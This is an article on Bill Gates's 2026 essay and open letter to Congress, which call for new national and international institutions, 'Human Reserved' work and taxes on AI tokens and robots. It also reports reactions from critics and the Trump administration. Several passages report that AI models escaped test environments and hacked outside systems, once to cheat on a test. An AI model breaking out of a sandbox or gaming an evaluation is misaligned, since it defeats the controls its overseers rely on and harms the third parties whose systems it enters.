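# Bill Gates's 2026 proposal for new national and global institutions to manage the AI transition

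## The essay and its background

On 26 August 2026 Bill Gates published an essay about artificial intelligence (AI) on his personal website, Gates Notes. Gates, then 70, co-founded Microsoft and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a philanthropy best known for its work in global health. The essay's headline is "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical.", and the web page is titled *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). The Wall Street Journal counted 5,784 words, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

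The essay is about the AI transition, the period in which AI and robots take over much of the work that now earns people a living, and the social and political effects that follow. Gates expects it to be one of the most turbulent times in human history even if things go well, and writes that "there is no plan" for it. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) sets out the dangers he has in mind: many jobs will disappear for good, criminals and terrorists will be able to do more harm, and AI companions could stunt children's development and take the place of human relationships. Gates also sees benefits in the technology. An abridged version of the essay, circulated as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, keeps several passages on them, including the prediction that poor farmers will soon get better advice on seeds, weather and crop disease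 than the richest farmers get today.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The systems behind these worries are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and computer code. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task rather than answering a single question. It breaks the task into steps, runs programs, looks things up and checks the results, sometimes working for hours without a person directing each step. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

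An incident from July 2026 shows that AI models can do things few human employees could do and no employer would want done. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI attributed this to the models' fixation on a narrow testing goal.

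Earlier office software made workers faster, but an AI agent can do the job itself, and the company using it pays by the token, the small unit of text or data by which AI firms bill. This has made displacement, the loss of a job to a machine, a practical worry. Agents still make mistakes, so somebody has to check their output, which slows displacement. In the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), Gates argues that the biggest change for workers will come when AI can do a job with almost no errors, since companies will then have every financial reason to let it run unsupervised. Robots are further behind, but Gates expects them to start competing for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade.

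### The three proposals

Gates offers three ideas. The first and most important is a set of new national and international institutions to manage the AI transition. The other two are "Human Reserved" work and taxes on AI tokens and robots.

Human Reserved is Gates's name for work that society keeps for people even when machines could do it. In an interview and essay that GeekWire summarized, he compares it to a nature reserve, land where people could build but choose not to. Some work would qualify because a human presence is the point of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens*, gives childcare and jury service as examples, and the essay adds the doctor who has to tell a patient about an incurable disease. Other work would qualify because the people who do it, such as a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction, could not easily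 move to anything else.

These two grounds lead to different rules. A rule that robots should never deliver a terminal diagnosis would be permanent, while one meant to spare today's construction workers could lapse as they retire. Gates does suggest phasing AI into some jobs over years or decades. He admits he cannot yet say who would decide what to reserve, by what criteria, how governments would stop companies from using robots anyway, or what would happen to trade between a country that allows robots to make a product and one that does not. The idea came partly from watching carers look after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. Gates told GeekWire that he has since discussed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, looking for ways to raise the reserved share of work to 40 percent, partly through shorter workdays and earlier retirement.

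Gates bases his tax proposal on how the American tax system treats workers and robots. An employer pays payroll taxes on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once. Gates would tax tokens and robots to weaken this incentive to automate, slow the move away from human labor a little, and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He wants the tax to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as those that make medicine and education cheaper.

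Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepts the robot tax but not the token tax. He told Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, that the token tax is "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter" because tokens measure effort, not the displacement of workers. He also said a tax on American tokens might send customers to Chinese models. The first objection is hard to answer because a lesson plan and the work of a dismissed clerk may use the same number of tokens. The exemptions Gates wants would therefore have to depend on who is buying the tokens and for what purpose, which a token count doesn't show. Gates responds to a different criticism, that such taxes are economically inefficient. He agrees that they are, but considers "a little inefficiency" acceptable if it keeps people in work.

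### How Gates's view changed

Gates first suggested the robot tax nine years before the essay, to little enthusiasm. For a long time, though, he was one of the better-known optimists about AI in general. *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'* (Prakash, 2023) reported that in March 2023 he named two revolutionary technologies he had seen: the graphical user interface (the icons and buttons that replaced typed commands) and AI tools such as ChatGPT. Even then, he acknowledged that AI might worsen inequity as well as reduce it.

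In 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the development of any AI more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Gates opposed the pause, telling ABC News that "if you just pause the good guys", you are probably hurting yourself. He made the argument at more length in a July blog post, described in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023). He argued that criminals would keep building new tools during a pause, so the people defending against them had to keep up. He wrote that societies had adopted speed limits and licensing rather than banning cars, and that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think".

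In February 2024, Gates was still brushing off fears of mass unemployment, according to Fortune (2024), and looking forward to a three-day working week and machines that make all the food. Huddleston reports in *Bill Gates* that a year later he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that within a decade the world would not need humans "for most things". By August 2025, the speed of AI progress was surprising him, according to Coacci (2025) in *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises'*. His annual letter of January 2026, which Fortune (2026) printed in full, was titled "Optimism with Footnotes".

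Gates predicted that machines would do most of the work before he became alarmed about it. The same technical forecast could lead to a three-day week or a collapse in employment, depending on how soon it comes true and who gets the gains. He has grown much more pessimistic about both.

Gates's position on slowing AI down has also changed, though less than it first seems. He writes in the essay that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI advances globally, but he does not expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives against it are too strong. In 2023 he objected that a pause would restrain only the well-behaved, an objection that would not apply to a truly global slowdown. His wish for more time is new. In 2023 he wanted defenders to keep developing AI as fast as attackers did, whereas in the essay he writes that society needs time to prepare for an upheaval.

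Gates explained the change in an hour-long interview with The New York Times the week before the essay came out. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the piece, under the title *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He gave two reasons for speaking up now. AI had improved far beyond his expectations, and the industry had ignored milestones that it once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for biological weapons. He said technology had stunned him three times, first in 1980, when he saw a graphical user interface, and again in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders came to his house to demonstrate what soon became ChatGPT. The third time was in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found these systems "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at coding, the subject he knows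 best.

This is good evidence about programming, since Gates built a company on it, but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, where he is extrapolating. He seems to know how strong his claim is, as he told the Times that he was staking everything he knows on the view that this time technology will not create more jobs than it destroys. He also said that people who understand AI are very worried in private but keep quiet in public for fear of upsetting investors. Gates knows most of these people, but his account is the only evidence readers have of what they say in private.

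### Interests, doubts and reception

Gates discloses in the essay that he still has financial ties to the technology industry and works with AI companies through the Gates Foundation, to which he has promised any profits. He writes that his views "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself", a line that The A.V. Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) quoted with some sarcasm. His ties are more relevant to what the essay leaves out than to its proposed tax on AI use, which they would not obviously lead anyone to support. A reader may fairly ask whether someone who works with AI companies, and hopes to spread their products in Africa, would be quick to call for a halt. The public record doesn't settle that question, and the reason Gates gives for not expecting a slowdown can be judged on its merits.

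The Times reported other doubts about Gates as an advocate. Gates conceded that his vast wealth and his past as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might count against him; a federal court found in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly under his leadership. Early in 2026, the release of emails belonging to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew new attention to Gates's dealings with him. Gates withdrew from an AI conference in February and answered questions from a House of Representatives committee for about six hours in June. GeekWire noted that he is not accused of wrongdoing, and he described his conduct to the Times as "mistakes". Gates argues that he should be heard anyway because he understands the technology, no longer runs a company that has to make a profit, and has spent decades working on inequality through the foundation.

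The essay got wide coverage. On the day it appeared, Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* quoted Gates as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. CTV News expected strong pushback from Silicon Valley and from members of the Trump administration who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. Etzioni said Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". The A.V. Club thought the ideas were fairly good but doubted that the current US government would act on them.

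### From the essay to the December letter

Gates kept up the campaign through the autumn of 2026, while the political argument over AI in the United States grew sharper.

- 26 August: Gates publishes the essay, and the Times and Axios interviews appear the same day.
- 31 August: Il Foglio prints its long extracts in Italian.
- 21 September: On the television program CBS Mornings, Gates responds to President Trump, who had called claims of serious harm from AI a "hoax". Trump is where everybody starts, Gates says in CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026), taking AI for one more technology like those of the past.
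- 27 September: Chen (2026), in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, reports that Gates sees people with bad intentions and access to AI tools as the more present danger.
- 29 September: Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reports on a conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein. Gates says that AI crossed danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity early in the year, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself is "insane".
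- 2 December: Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demands an immediate pause on advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders urges the country to treat AI as a national emergency, as Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, reports.
- 4 December: Gates publishes *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the members and members-elect of the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

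## What Gates proposes, and why he says no one is planning

The essay and the December letter both start by claiming that governments are not preparing for the AI transition. In a passage that Pringle quotes, Gates sees no "evidence that leaders, experts, and communities are confronting the challenges adequately". Taken literally, this is too strong, and the essay contains counterexamples. Gates mentions that Australia, the United Kingdom and Norway are bringing in measures to protect children online, and that China forbids minors to have virtual relatives or artificial romantic partners. He also welcomes some AI companies' proposed solutions to problems their own products cause. But he finds no plan for the whole transition that deals with jobs, security and children together and puts somebody in charge of it. This narrower claim is more plausible, and he offers several explanations for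 why no such plan exists.

### Why there is no plan

People tend to judge AI by the mistakes it used to make. Gates recalls that not long ago AI models failed at simple Sudoku puzzles and could not count the R's in "strawberry", which made it hard to imagine them replacing human thought. He believes researchers are fixing this quickly by building models that check their own work and improve themselves. In August he expected AI to soon be substantially better than humans at "many tasks", and by December he had changed this to "most tasks". He thinks Americans underestimate robots too, partly because much of the advanced work is in China and partly because the robots they do see dance badly in viral videos.

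Gates also thinks historical comparisons mislead people. The usual one is with the move from farm work to office work, which took several generations and gave people who left the land new jobs that needed human cognition. He thinks this comparison offers false comfort because AI can supply the cognition too. In the December letter he also rejects the comparison with personal computers and the internet as "totally misleading", because it leads people to expect a change that is neither radical nor rapid. He does accept that cheaper software will create new demand for software, and that some of that work will go to people for as long as they remain better at tasks such as design. His disagreement with those who trust the historical pattern is over how much of the new work AI will also take, and how soon.

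Then there is the industry's silence, which Gates puts down to money. Executives, he told the Times in the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, warn one another that frank talk endangers "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". In an interview with GeekWire he gave a full list of the milestones that he accuses the industry of ignoring:

- AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon.
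- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack.
- People become emotionally dependent on machines.
- AI wipes out large numbers of jobs.
- Developers lose control of the technology.

Gates believes AI is now crossing all five thresholds. Loss of control is the one that surprised him, since he had expected it to be a problem for "many years from now". He said most people in the industry tell him they might slow down if everybody else did. Even an executive who spoke up would have no reason to slow down alone.

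By December, AI company leaders were speaking more openly. Fried reports that Gates's letter endorses recent proposals for restrictions and safety standards from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Now that leaders of two of the strongest AI companies are publicly asking for rules, their reticence is a weaker explanation for the lack of a plan than it was in August, though competition between their companies explains it as well as before.

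Gates also criticizes politicians. "I'd say neither party is very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this," he told Axios. When GeekWire asked whether he had taken his proposals to the Trump administration, he replied that the interviewer might be able to tell him whom to talk to at the White House. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the federal government asks companies to submit their most powerful AI models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order bars officials from turning this scheme into a licensing requirement. Gates told GeekWire that it seemed "so empty" to him, because he could not tell what threshold the testers were looking for or what would happen if a model crossed it. Both are good questions. Voluntary testing can give officials early warning of what a model can do, but it gives them no power to stop a dangerous release.

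Gates's remaining explanation is that each part of government sees only its own area, while AI affects all of them. A labor ministry may follow the job market well and still miss AI's safety risks, he writes, and antitrust officials may know little about how the technology affects young people.

This last explanation, divided responsibility, supports his proposal most strongly. Better information could address ignorance about AI, and disclosure rules could address secrecy, without any new institution. But responsibility would still be divided even if every minister and member of Congress accepted Gates's forecast.

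### Why he wants to start before unemployment rises

Gates spreads his argument about timing over several parts of the essay and the interviews. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Once one company replaces workers with AI or robots and lowers its prices, its competitors have to do the same or lose customers.
2. This will happen across the economy, so no industry will have much room for the people another industry lets go.
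3. The new jobs that do appear will mostly require skills that take many years to learn.
4. The institutions that could manage all this will also take years to build.
5. A government that waits for unemployment to rise will therefore have nothing ready when people need it.

Gates illustrates the first step with a worker earning $20 an hour who is replaced by a robot costing $10 an hour. At those rates, an employer saves about $20,000 a year on each full-time job. A hotel that replaced ten such workers could use the roughly $200,000 a year it saved to lower its room prices. A competing hotel would then have to find the same savings, even if neither manager wanted fewer staff. Gates adds that if established businesses hold back, start-ups will go ahead.

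Gates uses the Great Depression to show why the usual remedies may not work. American unemployment reached roughly 25 percent in 1933 and stayed in double digits for much of the following decade, but jobs returned once demand, investment and growth recovered. He argues that job losses from AI will not reverse with the economic cycle, though he does not predict unemployment that high. Benefits that support people until employers hire again are of limited use to someone whose occupation has gone for good. He also cites research suggesting that factory closures contributed to a rise in opioid overdose deaths in parts of the United States, and asks readers to imagine similar pressure on white-collar and blue-collar workers nationwide.

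Delay would also weaken public finances. People who work fewer hours pay less income tax, so revenue would fall just as more of them needed training and support. Gates makes this point to support his taxes on tokens and robots, but it is also a reason to act early, because a government that sets up a new tax after its revenue has dropped has to borrow or cut spending in the meantime.

According to Gates, the people who need the most time to adjust have the least. His examples are a worker earning $20 an hour and an accounting worker replaced by a bot. Designing a retraining scheme can take a government years, but someone who has just lost a job has to pay rent at the end of the month.

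Nearly all of this depends on how fast AI displaces workers. If displacement took a generation, as the move away from farm work did, governments could build what they needed as they went along, and the fourth step would hardly matter. Gates concedes that the effect on white-collar jobs has been modest so far. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes his reply to anyone inclined to wait for more evidence, which is that by the time the effect is much larger, "it will be too late". So he is asking lawmakers to act on a forecast. Better job-loss statistics would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong. Mass retraining is riskier, and it fits a little awkwardly with the forecast, since someone has to choose which jobs to train people for while AI is spreading into most of them.

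The argument is weaker for biological and cyber risks. Gates told Axios that, robots aside, "the bad stuff is imminent". If so, institutions that take years to build will be too late for some of it, and governments would need quicker measures in the meantime. He also seems unsure whether anyone will act in time. At an Axios conference just before the December letter appeared, he said he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years. He hoped such incidents would get the United States to "wake up", which is close to the crisis-driven response he warns against in the essay.

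### The national coordinating body

Gates's highest priority is "a domestic and international framework for dealing with AI". He writes that governments will have to create new institutions because they designed none of their current ones for a technology that spreads so fast and affects so much. In the central passage on national institutions, Gates says that countries will need "bodies that can set priorities across government agencies" (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *Notes on Bill Gates’ AI manifesto*).

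The essay lists 13 areas that AI will affect: national security, law enforcement, elections, employment, taxation, energy, transportation, the financial system, education, public health, government IT systems, air and water, and public lands. Gates compares managing the AI transition with the US government's reorganization after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its largest since the Second World War, which was meant to improve a single function, national security. AI "will require much, much more", he writes. The comparison gives an idea of the size of the job, but it is not evidence that reorganizing works. That depends on how the new arrangements performed.

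The exemptions in Gates's token tax illustrate why setting priorities is a stronger power than sharing information. A tax authority would collect the money, but health and education officials would know more about which uses in their fields should be exempt, and labor officials would judge whether the tax was keeping anyone in work. These aims can conflict. For example, software may make a clinic cheaper to run by replacing its receptionists. A committee could tell each department what the others thought, but a national coordinating body like the one Gates describes could decide which aim came first. In his closing message to leaders, he urges them to handle the problem as a whole "rather than divvying it up into multiple bureaucratic fiefdoms".

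Gates leaves the design of such a body to a process in which national leaders regularly bring together economists, technologists, labor experts, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions are failing and what new powers governments may need. Countries would also learn from one another. This is a sensible order of work, but it leaves a gap in the reasoning, because Gates has already concluded that governments need new institutions before the meetings have established where the old ones fall short. If the participants decided that most agencies could cope with more staff and clearer instructions, the case for a new body would rest only on the few problems that no agency covers.

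### The global AI organization

Gates writes in his essay that a country that managed AI well at home would "still be exposed to risks that cross borders" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*). A pathogen that someone designs with a model's help in one country can infect people in any other. Gates therefore wants governments to build an international organization at the same time as the national bodies.

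Gates expects the new organization to be unlike any existing institution, but says it would need elements of nuclear weapons inspections, international aviation regulation, and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, "and more". He does not say which elements. He probably sees nuclear inspections as a model for checking whether states keep their promises, aviation regulation as a model for common technical standards, and the ozone agreements as a model for phasing out something harmful.

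Gates wants talks to begin in a smaller group, made up of the countries that host the leading AI developers and those that "control critical parts of the supply chain". They would start meeting now and agree on shared norms before competitive pressure makes cooperation harder. Developers train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, on specialized chips that very few companies can make, so a handful of governments could strongly influence who can build such models. A small group should also reach agreement more easily than the whole world would. But most of the people affected by its decisions would not be represented in it, including those in the low-income countries Gates most wants AI to help.

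Gates writes that it is fair to ask whether global institutions can design and run such a system, since governments move slowly and polarization within and between countries makes everything harder. He accepts that the system would require some cooperation between the United States and China.

The most specific rule Gates wants concerns biology. He told the Times that he wants new international agreements with clear criteria for monitoring and restricting extreme risks such as bioterrorism, because a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to develop new pathogens. He said he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI systems that someone could use to make new molecules and unleash a pandemic. He told GeekWire that monitoring would be compulsory for any model, free or commercial, that can design new molecules. Governments would also have to write the rule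 so that a company could not copy the model elsewhere and remove the monitoring. He called this "kind of like common sense", and complained that nobody had made a specific proposal to do it.

Monitoring is hardest for models that anyone can download. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch what customers ask for and refuse them. Once it has published the model, users can run and alter it privately, out of the company's sight. A rule requiring monitoring that nobody could remove would therefore amount to a ban on publishing models above some level of ability for download. The ban would also have to be international, since a model published in one country is available in all of them within hours. The same ability to design molecules that makes a model dangerous also helps researchers find drugs. Gates admits that the good and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate,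 which is presumably why he asks for review and monitoring rather than a prohibition on the models themselves.

### Why he does not want the companies in charge

Gates is glad that AI companies are suggesting solutions, but he does not think they should lead. He says that some of the issues lie outside their expertise and that in a democratic society "it's not their role to decide these things". He told the Times that the companies were only responding to market incentives, which might conflict with what was best for society. He also rejected the voluntary measures that the White House and industry leaders were working out, saying "No, thanks!" to self-regulation of "the most dangerous tool ever invented".

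Gates wants a public democratic process instead, involving elected officials, policymakers, educators, health workers, local officials and community leaders. He includes religious leaders because they spend their lives thinking about what it means to be human, and he praises Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI as a strong foundation. He argues that AI will disrupt the lives of millions of people, who should have some say in what happens. Communities are already raising concerns about the energy and water that data centers need, and Gates warns that without solutions some groups will push to stop AI altogether. Such a backlash could block the benefits he wants from AI in medicine and farming.

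His endorsement of the proposals from Amodei, Altman and Brockman is compatible with this, as long as companies suggest rules and elected officials decide on them. His timetable is harder to reconcile with the democratic process, because consulting teachers, nurses, mayors and clergy takes a long time and Gates insists that the world does not have "the luxury of moving slowly".

Another difficulty is that governments are among the dangers Gates describes. He warns that autonomous weapons will make governments better able to kill without a person taking part in the decision, and that AI will make it cheaper and easier for those in power to monitor and manipulate public opinion. The bodies he proposes would be government bodies with access to a lot of information about what the most powerful models can do. Courts, elections and a free press might keep such a body honest in a democracy, but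 the global AI organization would need to include countries that lack some or all of these.

### What the December letter adds

Gates promised in the essay to raise AI with lawmakers every time he visited Washington. The December letter turns that promise into a list of requests to one legislature, with a deadline of 100 days. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, gives the seven steps in Gates's order, and The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026) supplies much of the detail:

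1. Members of Congress and their staff would use AI in their own work, for instance to summarize bills, compare versions of them and analyze budgets.
2. Congress would fund pilot projects in public services, ready within 6 to 12 months, to replace old government software and make it easier to enroll for benefits. People who need help from a human being would still get it.
3. A single cross-agency office in the executive branch would direct AI policy, set up independent safety benchmarks and recruit experts into government.
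4. The government would track job losses better, pay for large-scale retraining and change tax rules to favor employing people over automation.
5. Developers of advanced models would share safety evaluations with the government before release and report serious incidents. Regulators would get powers to enforce restrictions.
6. AI companions for minors would have to meet federal standards, including age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships.
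7. The country would strengthen its defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, and build an early warning system that uses AI.

The first step addresses Gates's complaint that neither party knows much about AI, though it looks minor beside the rest. Lawmakers who use AI tools every day should find it easier to regulate them. The step is also the only one Congress could take without passing a law that binds anyone else.

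The third step is an American version of the national coordinating body. Gates argues that the country needs one because responsibility is so scattered that it is often unclear who is leading the defense against cyberattacks, or "who has the lead on bioterrorism defense" (Faisal, 2026, *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*). One of his examples is ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that searches computer systems for weaknesses on its own. According to Faisal, investigators have linked it to a hack of major South Korean banks, and in November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had used it against targets in defense, energy, semiconductors and healthcare. Those industries deal with different parts of the federal government, so a single tool can become a problem for several agencies at once.

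It is less clear how much power the office would have. In Fried's account, it could direct AI policy across federal agencies. The News International describes a body that would coordinate fragmented oversight, which could require much less power. Either way, the office would belong to the executive branch and so would normally answer to the president. Under President Trump, who has talked of a "hoax", a powerful office might set priorities very different from those Gates has in mind. Congress could limit that risk by writing the office's duties into law.

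On jobs, Marsano quotes Gates as arguing that "only the federal government has the capacity to respond at the necessary ...". Gates's precedents are the public employment programs of the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill that paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars Washington spent during the COVID pandemic. All three show that the government can act on a huge scale, but the G.I. Bill is a better precedent for acting early than the other two. Congress passed it in 1944, while most of the veterans it would help were still in uniform, whereas the Depression programs and the pandemic spending came after people had already lost their jobs.

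The fifth step is Gates's answer to the voluntary testing scheme that he called empty. It would make sharing evaluations compulsory, and the evaluations would cover biological risks, cyber risks and loss of control. Congress would also prohibit companies from releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards, a rule on free models that Gates had described to GeekWire. The step improves on the voluntary scheme but only partly answers the two questions he had raised about it. Giving regulators enforcement powers begins to answer what would happen when a model crossed the threshold. But "sufficiently powerful" does not define that threshold, so Congress or a regulator would have to turn the phrase into a test that a company could pass or fail.

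Gates's letter cites a September 2026 report from Anthropic that offers some evidence that the biological risk is more than theoretical. Anthropic described five cases in which people used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, a researcher spent weeks on experiments to adapt avian influenza to mammals. In another, someone who concealed their identity used Claude to redesign toxins for a national program. The cases don't show that anyone built a weapon, or that Claude made the decisive difference. But they support Gates's argument for mandatory monitoring, since the public knows about them only because Anthropic examined how people were using its models and chose to publish what it found. If the same people had used a downloaded model on their own computers, there might have been no record.

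The letter's international requests are more modest than the essay's proposal for a new world organization. Gates asks Congress to prepare for international frameworks to govern AI, and calls for cooperation, including with China, on cyber and biological risks. He wants progress by the time President Trump hosts the 2027 summit of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. China is not a member, so the summit would be more a deadline than a place to negotiate. Cooperation on these risks may be a more useful request than a new organization, because officials could start on it without first agreeing on a charter.

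### What the proposal leaves open

Gates is frank about the unanswered questions in his Human Reserved idea. The institutions, which he ranks above it, have at least as many:

- **Legal powers.** Gates does not say whether a national coordinating body could overrule a ministry, or whether the global AI organization could give orders to a company. Alexander infers from his scorn for self-regulation that the new institutions would need real power behind them, but the essay contains no list of powers.
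- **Membership.** The early talks are for countries with leading developers or a hold on the supply chain. How and when everyone else would join is open.
- **Funding.** Gates earmarks his token and robot taxes for displaced workers and names no source of money for the institutions themselves.
- **Voting.** Equal votes for all countries might drive away the United States and China, while a veto for each would let either of them block any decision that went against it.
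- **Enforcement.** For the United States, the December letter includes powers for federal regulators. There is no equivalent for a state that breaks an international rule.

These gaps make the proposal hard to judge, though an essay that calls for a process can reasonably leave some of them for that process to fill. Gates's description could fit either an advisory council with a small staff, which would cost little and probably change little, or a regulator able to block the release of a model.

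In *BGF – AIWS Responds To Bill Gates*, the Boston Global Forum shares Gates's alarm and agrees that there is no plan, but objects that all three of his ideas "remain incomplete at the point of enforcement". For example, a government can tax AI tokens when a company invoices for them, but someone who runs a model on privately owned hardware may produce no bill to tax. The forum says of the international framework that "an agreement without a means of verification is a declaration, not a regime", where verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a state or company keeps to a rule. The forum also doubts that the United States and China could agree on a system to stop governments from misusing AI, because they differ so much over citizens' power to check their own government.

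The Boston Global Forum is promoting its own projects, which it presents as the missing piece. They include a "Constitution for Humanity in the Age of AI" and a plan for chips with limits on AI built into the hardware. Its response contains no evidence that either would work, but its objection doesn't depend on them. The objection is a little unfair to Gates, since he names nuclear inspections as a model and so plainly has some kind of checking in mind. He has not said, however, what the inspectors would look at, who would have to let them in, or what would happen to a country that refused.

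## Whether existing agencies could manage the transition

Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who criticized the token tax, objected to Gates's call for new institutions within a day. He told Hutchinson that the United States should avoid new government agencies as far as possible. "What we need is for existing agencies to enact the right policies," he said. Etzioni accepts most of Gates's diagnosis but thinks new agencies are the wrong way to address an urgent problem.

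Etzioni also said that holding AI back until governments create new policies and global agencies conflicts with Gates's statement that the world must not move slowly. This is slightly unfair, because Gates does not ask anyone to halt AI while governments build the agencies. But timing is still a problem, because Gates says his framework will take years, while Etzioni thinks there is still time to act now but that "it may well be too late three years from now". If Etzioni is right, an agency that takes more than three years to set up will be of little use.

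Etzioni outlined this case without filling in the details. A new American agency needs a law, a budget, a Senate-confirmed head, staff and rules, which companies can challenge in court. An existing agency already has most of this and knows its field. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has reviewed medical software for years. An AI tool that misreads X-rays raises medical questions before general ones about AI, and a new AI agency would have to hire people who could answer them, probably from the FDA.

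Skilled staff are scarce in any case. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, blames rigid federal hiring rules for stalling recruitment. It also says existing federal AI centers lack statutory authority and proper funding. Congress could fix these problems without creating a new institution, which supports Etzioni's position. Until it does, existing agencies are poorly placed to manage the whole transition.

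### The Trump administration's case

The Trump administration also opposes new AI regulators, but it mostly wants existing agencies to do less about AI, rather than more as Etzioni does. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI U.S. policy.

The order mainly targeted state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones the department considered onerous. States that kept those onerous laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a national law that would override state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

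In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI and advised against creating any new federal rulemaking body for it. Under its recommendations, existing regulators with expertise in each sector would oversee AI, alongside industry-led standards.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) had made a fuller case for this approach in comments to the White House science office. It proposed that Congress override state and local rules on how companies design, train and test AI models, much as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating air fares and routes. States would keep general laws that apply to any technology, such as consumer protection. The policing of demonstrated harms would fall to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which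 enforces laws against workplace discrimination. This approach is sensible. A false advertisement is just as unlawful if a model wrote it, so a separate law for the model may add cost without adding protection.

The approach works best for harms that a court can put right afterwards, such as when a company has to repay a customer whom its chatbot misled. An agency that waits for a demonstrated harm would act too late against the biological risks that worry Gates, because nobody can repay the victims of a pandemic. The approach also fits job losses badly, because an employer who replaces staff with software usually breaks no law that an agency could enforce.

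In June 2026 the administration took a step toward checking models before they cause harm with its voluntary testing scheme. The White House finalized the scheme's arrangements in early August, according to GeekWire. In September Trump spoke in favor of leaving regulation unchanged.

Congress may not agree for much longer. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The coalition, Chamber of Progress, hopes they will pay more attention to consumer protection and access to the benefits of technology. Trump could still veto a bill creating a regulator, so its supporters probably also need Republican votes.

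### What existing agencies have done so far

The FTC offers the best American test of Etzioni's view because it is investigating AI companies under a power it already had. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

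The FTC can use that power only against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A company that exaggerates its safeguards may be deceiving its customers. It is harder to bring a case against a company that accurately describes a dangerous model and then releases it, especially if the people at risk are not its customers. The FTC also has no general power to approve models before release.

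The European Union has given its regulator much more power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026).

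The Commission seems ready to use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU law exempts research, which would prevent the Commission from acting on such tests, so the first big case may depend on whether the law applies at all.

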